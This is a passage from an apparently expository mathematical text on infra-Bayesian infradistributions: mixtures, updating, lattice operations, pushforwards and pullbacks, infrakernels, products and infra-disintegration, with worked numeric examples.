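A mixture gives each infradistribution hᵢ a fixed probability ζᵢ and averages the values:

(Eh)(f) = ζ₁·h₁(f) + ζ₂·h₂(f) + …

As a set, the mixture contains every average, with these weights, of one a-measure from each Hᵢ. Murphy can choose any member of each set independently but can't change the weights, so the lowest average he can reach is the average of the lowest values. The set and the functional therefore give the same expectations. For the two coin beliefs, the lowest chance of heads in the equal mixture is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest is the average of 0.6 and 0.9.

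This is how an agent forms a prior over hypotheses that are themselves infradistributions, as in the earlier meteor example.

A mixture of infinitely many infradistributions also needs a finite average Lipschitz constant. Let λᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of hᵢ. The condition is

ζ₁·λ₁ + ζ₂·λ₂ + … < ∞

For example, let hₙ(f) = min(f(H), 4ⁿ·f(T)) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which has Lipschitz constant 4ⁿ. A bet that loses 1 on tails and pays nothing on heads has value −4ⁿ under hₙ. With weights 1/2ⁿ, its value under the mixture would be −(2 + 4 + 8 + …), which is minus infinity. With weights 7/8ⁿ instead, the average Lipschitz constant is 7 and the bet's value is −7. The problem of infinite values doesn't arise for crisp hypotheses, whose Lipschitz constants are all 1, or under the August 2020 definition, where payoffs and values stay between 0 and 1.

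The same condition ensures that the mixture has compact almost-support. For any ε > 0, there is an n such that the hypotheses after the nth contribute less than ε/2 to the average Lipschitz constant. Each of the first n hypotheses has a compact ε/2-almost-support, and the union of these n sets is compact. If two payoff functions agree on that union, the first n hypotheses and the remaining ones each contribute at most ε/2 times the distance between the functions to the change in value, so the total change is at most ε times that distance.

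### Updating a prior

For a hypothesis hᵢ, an observed event E and an off-event payoff g, let

Pᵢ = hᵢ(1 on E, g off E) − hᵢ(0 on E, g off E)

This is the denominator in the update formula. If hᵢ is an ordinary probability distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of E. Appel and Kosoy prove that updating a mixture is equivalent to updating each hypothesis separately and reweighting the results as in Bayes' rule:

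(Eh)(f given E, g) = [sum over i of ζᵢ·Pᵢ·hᵢ(f given E, g)] / [sum over i of ζᵢ·Pᵢ]

To prove it, rearrange the update formula for a single hypothesis as

hᵢ(f on E, g off E) = hᵢ(0 on E, g off E) + Pᵢ·hᵢ(f given E, g)

Averaging both sides with the weights ζᵢ gives the mixture's value before normalisation. Normalisation subtracts the average of the first terms on the right and divides by the average of the Pᵢ, which gives the theorem's formula. The same proof works with a continuous likelihood function in place of E.

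For example, let hypothesis A be the three-state belief with corner points P = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and let hypothesis B be the single distribution (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The agent gives each a prior weight of 1/2 and then learns that state 3 did not occur.

| g | Pᵢ for A | Pᵢ for B | Posterior weight of A | Updated value of a bet on state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 × 0.625 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.583 |
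| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

The posterior weights depend on g. With g = 1, A's weight is based on the highest probability that any of its distributions assigns to the observation, and with g = 0 it is based on the lowest. Appel and Kosoy therefore interpret Pᵢ as the amount at stake in E, given what happens outside it, rather than simply as a probability.

If Pᵢ = 0, updating hᵢ alone would fail, but in a mixture hᵢ drops out when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mixture can be updated as long as at least one hypothesis with positive weight has Pᵢ > 0, so a broad prior protects against a failed normalisation.

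With unrestricted payoffs, a hypothesis with Pᵢ = 0 can still affect the value of losses. Suppose one hypothesis contains P and R = (0, 0, 1), the other contains only Q, and both have weight 1/2. After the agent learns that state 3 did not occur, with g = 0, the first hypothesis has Pᵢ = 0. Bets with non-negative payoffs have the same values as under Q conditioned on the observation. But a sure loss of 1 is worth (0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−0.8))/0.4 = −1.5, whereas it would be worth −1 under Q alone. The simple form of the theorem therefore requires every Pᵢ to be positive under the later definition.

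It also needs fixed prior weights. If Murphy can choose the weights from a set, the terms hᵢ(0 on E, g off E) no longer cancel, and his choice depends on how well the agent does off E under each hypothesis.

### The information order

Infradistributions have a natural order, in which h is above h′ if h(f) ≥ h′(f) for every payoff function f. By duality, this means the set for h lies inside the set for h′. Beliefs higher in the order leave Murphy fewer options and so contain more information. The union of two sets corresponds to the greatest lower bound (infimum) of the two beliefs, and the intersection to their least upper bound (supremum).

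Appel and Kosoy disagreed about whether to use this order. Appel's version matches domain theory, a branch of mathematics that orders partial data by how much it specifies. Kosoy prefers to put larger sets higher, as lattice theory and logic usually do.

| | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reading | The truth is in one set or the other | The truth is in both sets |
| Information order | Infimum | Supremum |
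| Set order | Supremum | Infimum |

Lattice theorists write ∧ for infimum and ∨ for supremum, and logicians use the same symbols for "and" and "or". The two uses agree in the set order but conflict in the information order, where "or" is an infimum. The drawback of Kosoy's convention is that the supremum of two beliefs takes the lower of their two values. Appel also suggested keeping the information order but writing ⊓ and ⊔ for infimum and supremum, as domain theorists do, which leaves ∧ and ∨ free for logic. Below, "infimum" and "supremum" refer to the information order.

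### Union

An agent that doesn't know which of two beliefs is right, and has no probabilities for them, can let Murphy decide. The value of a bet is then the lower of its two values:

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = min(h₁(f), h₂(f))

The infimum of two infradistributions corresponds to the union of H₁ and H₂, together with the mixtures of their members. For the two coin beliefs, the intervals overlap and their union is already convex. If the intervals didn't overlap, the mixtures would fill the gap between them. The infimum always exists. The minimum of two concave functionals is concave, and the union of a compact almost-support for h₁ and one for h₂ is a compact almost-support for both.

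An infinite family has an infimum if its members share an upper bound on their Lipschitz constants and, for every ε, share a compact ε-almost-support. The first condition rules out the functionals min(f(H), 4ⁿ·f(T)), which have no common Lipschitz bound. Their infimum would assign minus infinity to the bet that loses 1 on tails. The second rules out the point masses on the whole numbers, which all have Lipschitz constant 1, but no finite set is an ε-almost-support for all of them when ε is below 1. Their infimum would be inf f(n), which isn't an infradistribution.

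### Intersection

If both beliefs are correct, the agent can discard every a-measure that isn't in both sets. Intersecting two closed, convex, upper-complete sets gives another, so the set side needs no further completion. The formula for the functional is more complicated:

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂)

where the supremum runs over all p between 0 and 1 and all payoff functions f₁ and f₂ with p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ ≤ f. In effect, the agent divides the bet into two parts and values each part under a different belief. Any infradistribution h above both beliefs must value f at least this highly, since monotonicity and concavity give

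h(f) ≥ p·h(f₁) + (1 − p)·h(f₂) ≥ p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂)

The higher of h₁(f) and h₂(f) is the right value for the coin, but in general it can be too low. Suppose there are three states, and the first belief is only that state 1 has probability at least 0.2, while the second is only that state 2 has probability at least 0.3. A bet that pays 1 in either of these states is worth 0.2 under the first belief and 0.3 under the second. Together, the beliefs imply that the bet pays with probability at least 0.5, so it is worth 0.5. The formula gives this value by writing the payoffs (1, 1, 0) as the average of (2, 0, 0), which is worth 0.4 under the first belief, and (0, 2, 0), which is worth 0.6 under the second.

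The split uses a payoff of 2, so it cannot be used if payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. Under the August 2020 definition, the value of the combined bet is only 0.3. The completed sets for both beliefs then contain the a-measure with masses (0, 0.1, 0.7) and offset 0.2, and this a-measure gives the bet a value of 0.3.

Two beliefs have no supremum if they contradict each other. Suppose one belief puts the probability of heads in [0.2, 0.3] and the other puts it in [0.5, 0.6]. Let the payoff f₁ be −t on heads and t on tails, and let f₂ be the reverse. Their average is 0, but f₁ is worth 0.4t under the first belief and f₂ is worth 0 under the second. The formula therefore gives the constant payoff 0 a value of at least 0.2t for every t > 0, so the value is infinite.

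A supremum can also fail to exist when the sets overlap. Let h₁(f) = f₁, which represents certainty of state 1, and let h₂(f) = min(f₁ + 0.5, f₂). The only measure in both sets is the unit mass on state 1, and its offset must be at least 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 for the constant 0 and 1.5 for the constant 1, so the intersection isn't normalised. Normalising it would return h₁, which isn't above h₂, because h₂ is 0.5 at the payoffs (0, 1) and h₁ is 0.

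The supremum sup(h₁, h₂) is an infradistribution as long as it is normalised, meaning that sup(h₁, h₂)(0) = 0 and sup(h₁, h₂)(1) = 1. Appel's proof of compact almost-support works with functionals and needs a continuous selection theorem. The duality gives a much shorter proof, because every measure in the intersection belongs to the compact set of measures for H₁.

An infinite family of infradistributions has a supremum if every finite subfamily has one. In each set, the a-measures with b = 0 form a compact set, and so do those with λ + b = 1. If every finite collection of compact sets of either kind has a common member, then all the sets of that kind have one, so the full intersection is normalised. This can fail without compactness. For example, for each n there is a set of all probability distributions on the whole numbers from n upwards. Any finite number of these sets have members in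 common, but no distribution belongs to all of them. These sets are not infradistributions because they fail projected compactness.

### Pushforward along a function

A belief about inputs implies a belief about outputs. Let g be a continuous function from X to Y, and let h be a belief about X. To value a bet f on the output, the agent treats it as a bet on the input that pays f(g(x)) at x. The pushforward of h is therefore

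(g∗h)(f) = h(f∘g)

where f∘g is the function that applies g and then f. It is continuous because both f and g are.

For each a-measure in the set, the pushforward moves the mass at each point x to g(x) and keeps the offset unchanged. For example, suppose g maps state 1 to "yes" and every other state to "no". The pushforward then sends P to probabilities (0.1, 0.9) for "yes" and "no", and Q to (0.6, 0.4), so the three-state belief becomes one in which the chance of "yes" is between 0.1 and 0.6. If C is a compact ε-almost-support for h, then its image g(C) is one for the pushforward of h.

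Under the later definition, the new set needs no completion. Moving the mass is linear, so the set stays convex, and projected compactness keeps it closed. The August 2020 definition may require upper completion if g misses some outcomes in Y, because one can then add sa-measures with mass on those outcomes.

Mixing and pushing forward along g can happen in either order. In terms of functionals, both orders give the average of hᵢ(f∘g). Appel noted that proving this directly for sets would be much harder. Pushforward also commutes with the infimum, but not always with the supremum. For example, certainty of state 2 and certainty of state 3 are contradictory beliefs, but if g maps state 1 to "yes" and every other state to "no", both push forward to certainty of "no".

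### Pullback

The reverse problem is to find what a belief about outputs implies about inputs. Many beliefs about X may push forward to the same h on Y. The pullback is the least informative of them, and its value for a bet f on the input is

(g*h)(f) = sup of h(f′) over all f′ with f′∘g ≤ f

The agent considers bets f′ on the output that never pay more than f does, and takes the highest value that h assigns to any of them. The best such bet would give each output the lowest payoff that f gives to any input leading to it. That function may be discontinuous, so the formula takes a supremum over the continuous functions below it.

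The pullback is simpler in set form, where it consists of every a-measure on X whose pushforward lies in H. Appel and Kosoy prove that the pullback is the infimum of all infradistributions that push forward to h.

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of state 1 is between 0.1 and 0.6. Pulling this belief back to the three states gives

(g*h)(f) = min over q in [0.1, 0.6] of q·f₁ + (1 − q)·min(f₂, f₃)

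Murphy can divide the remaining probability between states 2 and 3 however he likes.

Two conditions ensure that the pullback is an infradistribution. First, the image g(X) must support h, so that h doesn't depend on a function's values at outputs that g never produces. Suppose h gives probability 1/2 to such an output. The function f′ that equals t there and 0 elsewhere satisfies f′∘g ≤ 0 and has h(f′) = t/2. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the pullback would give the constant 0 an infinite value. In terms of measures, no measure on X pushes forward to one with mass at that output.

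The second condition is that g is proper, meaning that the inputs g maps into any compact set of outputs form a compact set. A function that sends every whole number to the same output y isn't proper, and if h is certain of y, the pullback would be inf f(n), which doesn't have compact almost-support. When g is proper, a measure whose pushforward has mass at most ε outside a compact set C also has mass at most ε outside the compact set of inputs that g maps into C. Every continuous function on a compact space is proper.

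Pulling a belief h back along g and then pushing it forward returns h. For a bet f on the output, the two steps give the supremum of h(f′) over all bets f′ with f′∘g ≤ f∘g, that is, f′ ≤ f on g(X). Since g(X) supports h, every such f′ satisfies h(f′) ≤ h(f), so the supremum is h(f).

The reverse order can lose information. Pushing h forward and then pulling it back assigns f the supremum of h(f′∘g) over functions f′ with f′∘g ≤ f. By monotonicity, this is at most h(f). Under the original three-state belief, a bet that pays 1 in state 2 is worth 0.2. The pushforward keeps only the chance of state 1, so after the pullback Murphy can put all the remaining probability on state 3, and the bet is worth 0.

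### Which types each operation preserves

In the table below, "Yes" means that the result has the type whenever all the original beliefs do, provided that the operation succeeds.

| Operation | Homogeneous | 1-Lipschitz | Cohomogeneous | C-additive | Crisp | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supremum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
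| Pushforward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pullback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updating | If g = 0 | No | If g = 1 | No | No | No |

The first five types are linear conditions on the λ and b of minimal points, so averaging a-measures preserves them. The mixture and the infimum therefore preserve them too, since the infimum only adds averages to the union. In an intersection, the smallest offset for a measure m is the larger of its smallest offsets in H₁ and H₂, so it satisfies any condition that both of those satisfy. Pushforward and pullback don't change the λ or b of any a-measure.

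Sharp beliefs stay sharp under the infimum, supremum, pushforward and pullback because these operations take the union, intersection, image and preimage, respectively, of the compact sets of possible outcomes. A mixture of sharp beliefs may not be sharp, because it introduces fixed odds. For example, mixing certainty of heads and certainty of tails equally gives a fair coin, which isn't sharp because Murphy can't choose the outcome.

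Updating can change the type of a sharp belief, as it can for a crisp one. Suppose a belief lets Murphy choose any of three states, and the agent learns that state 3 did not occur. With g = 1, the updated value is min(f₁, f₂, 1). For payoffs up to 1, this equals the value under the sharp belief on states 1 and 2, but a sure payoff of 2 has a value of only 1. With g = 0, normalisation fails.

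## Infrakernels and products

Pushing a belief forward along a function assumes that each input has exactly one output, but often an input determines only what the agent should believe about the output. In ordinary probability, a Markov kernel expresses this by assigning each point x in a space X a probability distribution on a space Y. For example, a kernel might assign each level of household income a distribution over house sizes. An infrakernel K instead assigns each x an infradistribution K(x) on Y, so Murphy's options for the output can vary with the input.

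The crisp case was already familiar from credal networks, which are Bayesian networks with credal sets in place of single distributions. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) considers "separately specified" conditional credal sets, one for each value of the conditioning variable. Such a collection is a crisp infrakernel if the variable has finitely many values and the credal sets are compact.

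### The three conditions

Suppose an agent has a belief h about x, and its payoff f(x, y) depends on both the input and the output. For a fixed x, let f(x, ·) be the payoff as a function of y alone. The agent can first work out the value F(x) = K(x)(f(x, ·)) for each x, and then use h to value F. This only works if F is bounded and continuous, because h is defined only for such functions. Appel and Kosoy therefore require an infrakernel to meet three conditions:

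1. Shared Lipschitz bound: there is one number L such that |K(x)(f) − K(x)(f′)| ≤ L·d(f, f′) for every x and all payoff functions f and f′ on Y.
2. Pointwise convergence: if xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every payoff function f on Y.
3. Shared compact almost-supports: for every compact set of inputs and every ε > 0, one compact set of outputs is an ε-almost-support for K(x) at every x in the set of inputs.

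Without a shared Lipschitz bound, F may be unbounded. For each whole number n, let K(n) be the functional min(f(H), 4ⁿ·f(T)) from the previous section. A bet that loses 1 on tails then has F(n) = −4ⁿ. A mixture could include all these functionals with suitable weights, but an infrakernel has to work with every belief about its input.

Without pointwise convergence, F may be discontinuous. Suppose x lies in [0, 1], and K(x) assigns probability 1 to heads when x = 0 and probability 1 to tails otherwise. For a bet on heads, F(0) = 1 and F(x) = 0 for every positive x.

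Without shared compact almost-supports, the joint belief about x and y may not have compact almost-support. Let the inputs be 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, let the outputs be the whole numbers, and define

K(0)(f) = f(0) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n)

Every K(x) has Lipschitz constant 1. For any bounded f, the offset n eventually exceeds every difference between values of f, so K(1/n)(f) equals f(0) for large n, and pointwise convergence holds. If Murphy chooses x freely, a payoff of −t at the pair (1/n, n) and 0 everywhere else has value n − t when t exceeds n. For any fixed n, the ratio of the loss in value, t − n, to t approaches 1 as t grows. Every compact region of pairs excludes (1/n, n) for large enough n, so none is an ε-almost-support for any ε below 1.

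Appel and Kosoy use all three conditions to prove that F is continuous. If xₙ converges to x, the functions f(xₙ, ·) converge uniformly to f(x, ·) on a shared compact almost-support. The Lipschitz bound limits the effect of their difference on this set, and the almost-support condition limits its effect outside the set. By pointwise convergence, K(xₙ)(f(x, ·)) converges to K(x)(f(x, ·)).

The third condition holds if Y is compact or if K is a Markov kernel that meets the second condition. Markov kernels have Lipschitz constant 1, so they only need to be continuous. General infrakernels are almost the same as bounded continuous maps into the space of infradistributions, under a suitable distance on that space.

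### The semidirect product

The semidirect product of h and K is the joint belief about x and y:

(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)))

where x ↦ … denotes the function that sends x to the expression after the arrow. For an ordinary distribution of incomes and a Markov kernel from income to house size, this is the joint distribution of income and house size.

In the general case, Murphy chooses twice. His first choice, from H, determines the probability of each x, and after x is known he chooses from K(x). He makes the first choice knowing how he will make the second, so one calculates the value backwards, starting with the second choice.

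For example, a gambler will toss one of two coins. The chance that it is coin A is between 0.3 and 0.5, and otherwise it is coin B. Coin A lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and coin B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A bet pays 1 if coin A lands heads or coin B lands tails. Its worst-case value is 0.2 if the coin is A and 0.3 if it is B, so Murphy makes A as likely as he can, and the bet is worth

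0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25

He uses the lowest chance of heads for coin A and the highest for coin B. An infrakernel lets him make these choices separately.

On the set side, a selection s describes Murphy's second choice. It picks an a-measure s(x) = (mₓ, bₓ) from the set for K(x) at every x. The selection must be measurable, so that its integrals exist, and the scales and offsets that it picks must be bounded. Combining s with an a-measure (m, b) from H gives a joint a-measure whose value for f is

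b + ∫ [mₓ(f(x, ·)) + bₓ] dm(x)

The new measure spreads the mass at each x over the outputs according to mₓ. The new offset is b plus the integral of bₓ with respect to m, because the agent collects bₓ only if x occurs. Appel and Kosoy track bₓ as mass on an extra point added to Y. The set for h⋉K consists of all these joint a-measures, after closure, convex hull and upper completion. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* restates the construction for homogeneous ultracontributions, which have no offsets, so the second choice involves only measures.

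The semidirect product is always an infradistribution. It needs no normalisation because h and every K(x) map the constants 0 and 1 to themselves. The total mass of a joint a-measure is the integral of the scales λₓ with respect to m, so the Lipschitz constant of h⋉K is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of h and K. To show compact almost-support, let C be a compact ε-almost-support for h, and let D be one for every K(x) with x in C. The mass outside C × D is then at most ε times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants.

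If h and every K(x) share one of the six types from homogeneous to sharp, then h⋉K also has that type. For example, cohomogeneous beliefs have λₓ + bₓ = 1 at every x, so the new mass and offset sum to λ + b, which is also 1. Appel and Kosoy also combine successive kernels into one, and they extend the product to infinite sequences if every kernel is C-additive.

### Recovering the belief about x

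Projecting a joint probability distribution back to X returns the distribution one started with. For infradistributions, this can fail. If a bet f depends only on x, then f(x, ·) is the constant f(x), and the projected belief gives the bet the value

h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x)))

This equals h(f) if K(x)(c) = c for every x and every constant c, that is, if every K(x) is C-additive. The condition is also necessary for the projection to return h for every h, because taking h to be the point mass at x gives K(x)(c) = c.

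For a counterexample, let x be the result of a fair coin toss. Let K(heads) be the homogeneous belief with measures (0.25, 0.75) and (1.5, 0.5), whose masses are 1 and 2, and let K(tails) be a single probability distribution. A bet that loses 1 on heads should be worth −0.5, but K(heads) gives the constant −1 the value −2, so the projected belief gives the bet the value 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The agent's belief about the coin has changed because Murphy can double the mass after seeing heads. A bet that wins 1 on heads is still worth 0.5, because Murphy then chooses the measure with mass 1.

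Cohomogeneous kernels can give constants above 1 values that are too low. For example, the three-state belief after the update with g = 1 gives the constant 2 a value of 1.5.

### Pushforward along a kernel

If the agent only cares about the output, it can project h⋉K to Y. The result is the pushforward of h along K:

K∗(h)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f))

In set form, each a-measure (m, b) in H gives a mixture of the sets K(x), weighted by m, with b added to every offset. The pushforward's set is the union of these mixtures, again up to closure, convex hull and upper completion. If K is a Markov kernel, Murphy has only one distribution to choose from in each K(x), so each (m, b) produces a single a-measure with offset b.

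Two operations from the previous section are special cases of pushing h forward along an infrakernel K. If K(x) assigns probability 1 to g(x), the result is the pushforward along the function g. If h is an ordinary probability distribution over numbered hypotheses and K(i) is hypothesis i, the result is their mixture. Pushing forward along a Markov kernel preserves every type except sharpness, because the kernel can introduce fixed probabilities.

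### The direct product and the order of choice

If K(x) is the same belief h₂ for every x, the semidirect product becomes the direct product:

(h₁×h₂)(f) = h₁(x ↦ h₂(f(x, ·)))

For two probability distributions, this is the usual product, and the order of integration doesn't matter, though it does for infradistributions in general. Murphy's options for y are the same at every x, but he may choose differently among them after seeing x.

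Suppose one bit is wholly unknown, so that the belief about it is min(f(0), f(1)), and an independent fair coin also shows 0 or 1. A bet pays 1 if the two match. If Murphy sets the bit first, the coin matches it with probability 1/2 whichever value he chose, so the bet is worth 1/2. If the coin is flipped first, he sees the result and sets the bit to the other value, so the bet is worth 0. In both orders, the coin alone is fair and the bit alone is wholly unknown.

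The order is therefore part of the agent's belief. The unknown bit should come first if the agent is sure that the bit cannot depend on the coin. If the bit might depend on the coin in an unknown way, the coin should come first.

Strong independence is a stricter notion of independence that doesn't let Murphy react at all. He picks one distribution for x and one for y in advance, and the joint distribution is their product. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* calls this reasonable if each credal set is supposed to contain a single correct model. For crisp beliefs, strong independence never gives a bet a lower value than the direct product in either order, because Murphy has fewer options.

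The direct product is associative, so three or more beliefs can be multiplied without brackets as long as their order stays fixed. Projecting h₁×h₂ to X returns h₁ if h₂ is C-additive. Projecting it to Y returns h₂ if h₁ is C-additive. This is because a function f that depends only on y has the same value h₂(f) at every x, and a C-additive h₁ returns that constant unchanged.

### The free product

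The free product h₁∗h₂ combines an agent's belief h₁ about x with its belief h₂ about y when it knows nothing about how x and y are related. Its set consists of all a-measures on X × Y whose projections to X and Y lie in H₁ and H₂, respectively. Equivalently, h₁∗h₂ is the supremum of the pullbacks of h₁ and h₂ to X × Y. The free product is commutative, since neither variable comes first, and it is also associative.

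For two fair coins, the free product contains every joint distribution in which each coin is fair. In one of these distributions the coins always differ, so a bet that pays 1 if they match is worth 0. The direct product contains only the distribution in which the coins are independent, so the same bet is worth 1/2.

| Joint belief | Value of matching: unknown bit and fair coin | Value of matching: two fair coins |
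|---|---|---|
| Direct product, unknown bit first | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Direct product, fair coin first | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strong independence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Free product | 0 | 0 |

The free product can still give useful guarantees. If two events have probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the probability that at least one fails to occur is at most 0.2 + 0.3, so a bet on both is worth 0.5, compared with 0.56 if the events were independent.

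Projecting a joint a-measure changes neither its total mass nor its offset, so Murphy can only combine a-measures from H₁ and H₂ that agree on both. The free product therefore exists exactly when two conditions hold:

1. H₁ and H₂ contain a-measures with b = 0 and the same λ.
2. H₁ and H₂ contain a-measures with λ + b = 1, the same λ and the same b.

Both conditions hold if each belief is either homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, because each set then contains a probability distribution with no offset. They fail when a fair coin is combined with the three-state belief after the update with g = 0.5. That belief's a-measures range from λ = 2/3, b = 1/3 to λ = 4/3, b = 0, while the coin's all have λ = 1. At λ = 1 the smallest offset is 1/6, so the joint set would assign the constant function 0 a value of 1/6.

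On spaces that aren't compact, the separate pullbacks may not be infradistributions, because the projections aren't proper. Their intersection still has compact almost-support. If every measure in H₁ has mass at most ε/2 outside a compact set C, and every measure in H₂ has mass at most ε/2 outside a compact set D, then every joint measure in the intersection has mass at most ε outside C × D. The argument extends to countably many beliefs if the two halves are replaced with ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on.

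If both beliefs are C-additive, projecting the free product returns each of them. Otherwise, a projection may contain more information than the original belief. For example, suppose the homogeneous belief with measures (0.25, 0.75) and (1.5, 0.5) is combined with a fair coin in a free product. Only (0.25, 0.75) remains, because it is the only measure with mass 1. The value of a bet on state 2 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the coin is unrelated to the bet.

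### Uncertainty about the prior

A Bayesian prior gives each hypothesis a fixed probability. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about these probabilities can instead hold a crisp belief Z, a compact convex set of possible priors. Pushing Z forward along the kernel that sends i to hypothesis hᵢ gives

h(f) = min over ζ in Z of [ζ₁·h₁(f) + ζ₂·h₂(f) + …]

so Murphy chooses the prior and then, within each hypothesis, the a-measure.

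The program by Aryal and colleagues implements the two extreme cases. Its "classical" mixture uses fixed weights. Its "Knightian" mixture has no weights and evaluates the union of the hypotheses by its worst member, which amounts to letting Z contain every prior. A crisp Z also covers the cases between them. For example, the two hypotheses could be the distributions P = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

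| Prior probability of Q | Bet on state 1 | Bet on state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Wholly unknown | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last row is the original three-state belief. With infinitely many hypotheses, projected compactness rules out a wholly unknown prior, just as it rules out complete ignorance about a whole number.

A related construction, the coproduct, is for an agent that doesn't know which of two separate spaces, X or Y, it is in. If its beliefs are h₁ for X and h₂ for Y, the coproduct evaluates a payoff function by applying h₁ to its restriction to X and h₂ to its restriction to Y, then taking the lower value. This lets Murphy choose the space and then the worst case within it.

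### Infra-disintegration

By the classical disintegration theorem, any joint probability distribution on X × Y is the semidirect product of a distribution on X and conditional distributions on Y, one for each x. The conditional distributions are unique except on a set of x with probability 0. By Appel and Kosoy's narrower infra-disintegration theorem, updating a belief that is already a semidirect product h⋉K gives another semidirect product, h′⋉K′.

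Let E be the observed event and g(x, y) the off-event payoff. For each x, define

β(x) = K(x)(0 on E, g off E)

α(x) = K(x)(1 on E, g off E) − β(x)

where K(x) applies to these payoffs as functions of y. The number β(x) is what the agent can expect at x if it earns nothing when E occurs. The number α(x) is the amount at stake in E at x, like Pᵢ for a hypothesis in the previous section. The two parts of the updated belief are

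K′(x) = K(x) updated on E with off-event payoff g, for that x

h′(f) = [h(α·f + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)]

The new kernel K′ comes from updating each conditional belief as if x were known. But normalising K(x) subtracts the offset β(x) and divides by α(x), and Murphy's choice of x depends on both. The formula for h′ therefore multiplies by α(x) and adds β(x) back before applying h. The rest of the formula is the usual normalisation.

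The proof takes two steps. By the update formula for K(x),

K(x)(f on E, g off E) = α(x)·K′(x)(f(x, ·)) + β(x)

Applying h to both sides gives the value of "f on E, g off E" under h⋉K. Subtracting h(β) and dividing by h(α + β) − h(β) gives the updated value on the left and (h′⋉K′)(f) on the right. The same argument works with a continuous likelihood function in place of E.

The first step requires α(x) > 0. Where α(x) = 0, losses can still matter, as they did in the previous section for the hypothesis containing P and R. Appel and Kosoy state the theorem for arbitrary h and K, but if payoffs are unrestricted, the theorem needs a further condition, such as α being positive throughout the support of h.

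An agent can use the theorem to update an uncertain prior. Suppose g = 1, the prior over hypotheses P and Q is wholly unknown, and the agent learns that state 3 did not occur.

| Hypothesis | α | β | Conditional belief K′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.75, 0.25) |

Writing f_P and f_Q for the payoffs under the two hypotheses, the updated belief about which of them is true is

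h′(f) = [min(0.4·f_P + 0.6, 0.8·f_Q + 0.2) − 0.2]/0.8 = min(0.5·f_P + 0.5, f_Q)

A bet on state 1 has f_P = 0.25 and f_Q = 0.75, so h′ gives it a value of min(0.625, 0.75) = 0.625, matching the direct calculation. h′ is no longer a set of priors, since it gives P a mass of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5. Separate conditioning produces the same K′ but leaves the hypotheses completely unknown, so the two rules differ only in the belief about the hypotheses.

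The same method lets an agent infer a hidden state from an observation. Suppose the gambler with coins A and B sees the toss land heads, again with g = 1. Then β, the lowest chance of tails, is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and α is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. The smallest average of β is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.33. For a bet that the coin is A, α·f + β is 1 for A and 0.3 for B, and its value under h is 0.51. The updated value of the bet is therefore (0.51 − 0.33)/0.67 ≈ 0.27, down from 0.3 before the toss. The value of a bet on B rises from 0.5 to about 0.55.

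### Limits of the theorem

The updated kernel K′ may lack a shared Lipschitz bound, because updating K(x) divides by α(x). For each whole number n ≥ 2, let K(n) allow probabilities of E from 1/n to 1/2. With g = 0, α(n) = 1/n, so the normalised measures in K′(n) have masses from 1 to n/2, and no single bound covers every n. The lack of a shared bound is not a problem for h′⋉K′, because h′ multiplies the values from K′(n) by α(n). Similarly, in ordinary probability, an unbounded function can have a finite expectation if its large values are improbable enough.

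On any compact set of inputs where α is positive, α has a positive minimum, so K′ has a Lipschitz bound there. K′ also keeps the other two properties of an infrakernel on the region where α is positive. It may not extend continuously beyond that region, whereas in the classical theorem one can choose conditional distributions arbitrarily wherever x has probability 0. The region is open, so it is a Polish space and can serve as the domain of K′.

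The theorem also doesn't factorise every joint infradistribution. For example, the free product of two fair coins can't be written as h⋉K. Suppose it could, with h describing the first coin and K giving the second coin's infradistribution for each outcome of the first. A bet on heads for the first coin is worth 1/2, so h(1, 0) = 1/2, where the payoffs are listed for heads and then tails. Let a be the value that K(heads) gives to a bet on heads for the second coin. By monotonicity and concavity, a bet that the coins match is worth at least h(a, 0) ≥ a·h(1, 0) = a/2. The free product gives this bet 0, so a = 0. Similar arguments with the bets that the coins match and that they differ show that K(heads) and K(tails) both give 0 to a bet on either side of the second coin. A bet on heads for the second coin would then be worth h(0, 0) = 0, but the free product gives it 1/2.

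In the free product, Murphy can make the second coin land either way after seeing the first, but the second coin's overall chance of heads must be 1/2. What he does after the first coin lands heads therefore restricts what he can do after it lands tails. An infrakernel can't express this restriction, because it lets him choose separately at each x. According to Appel, Kosoy had found conditions under which a joint infradistribution does factorise, but Appel and Kosoy left them for later work.

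## Composition and the infradistribution monad

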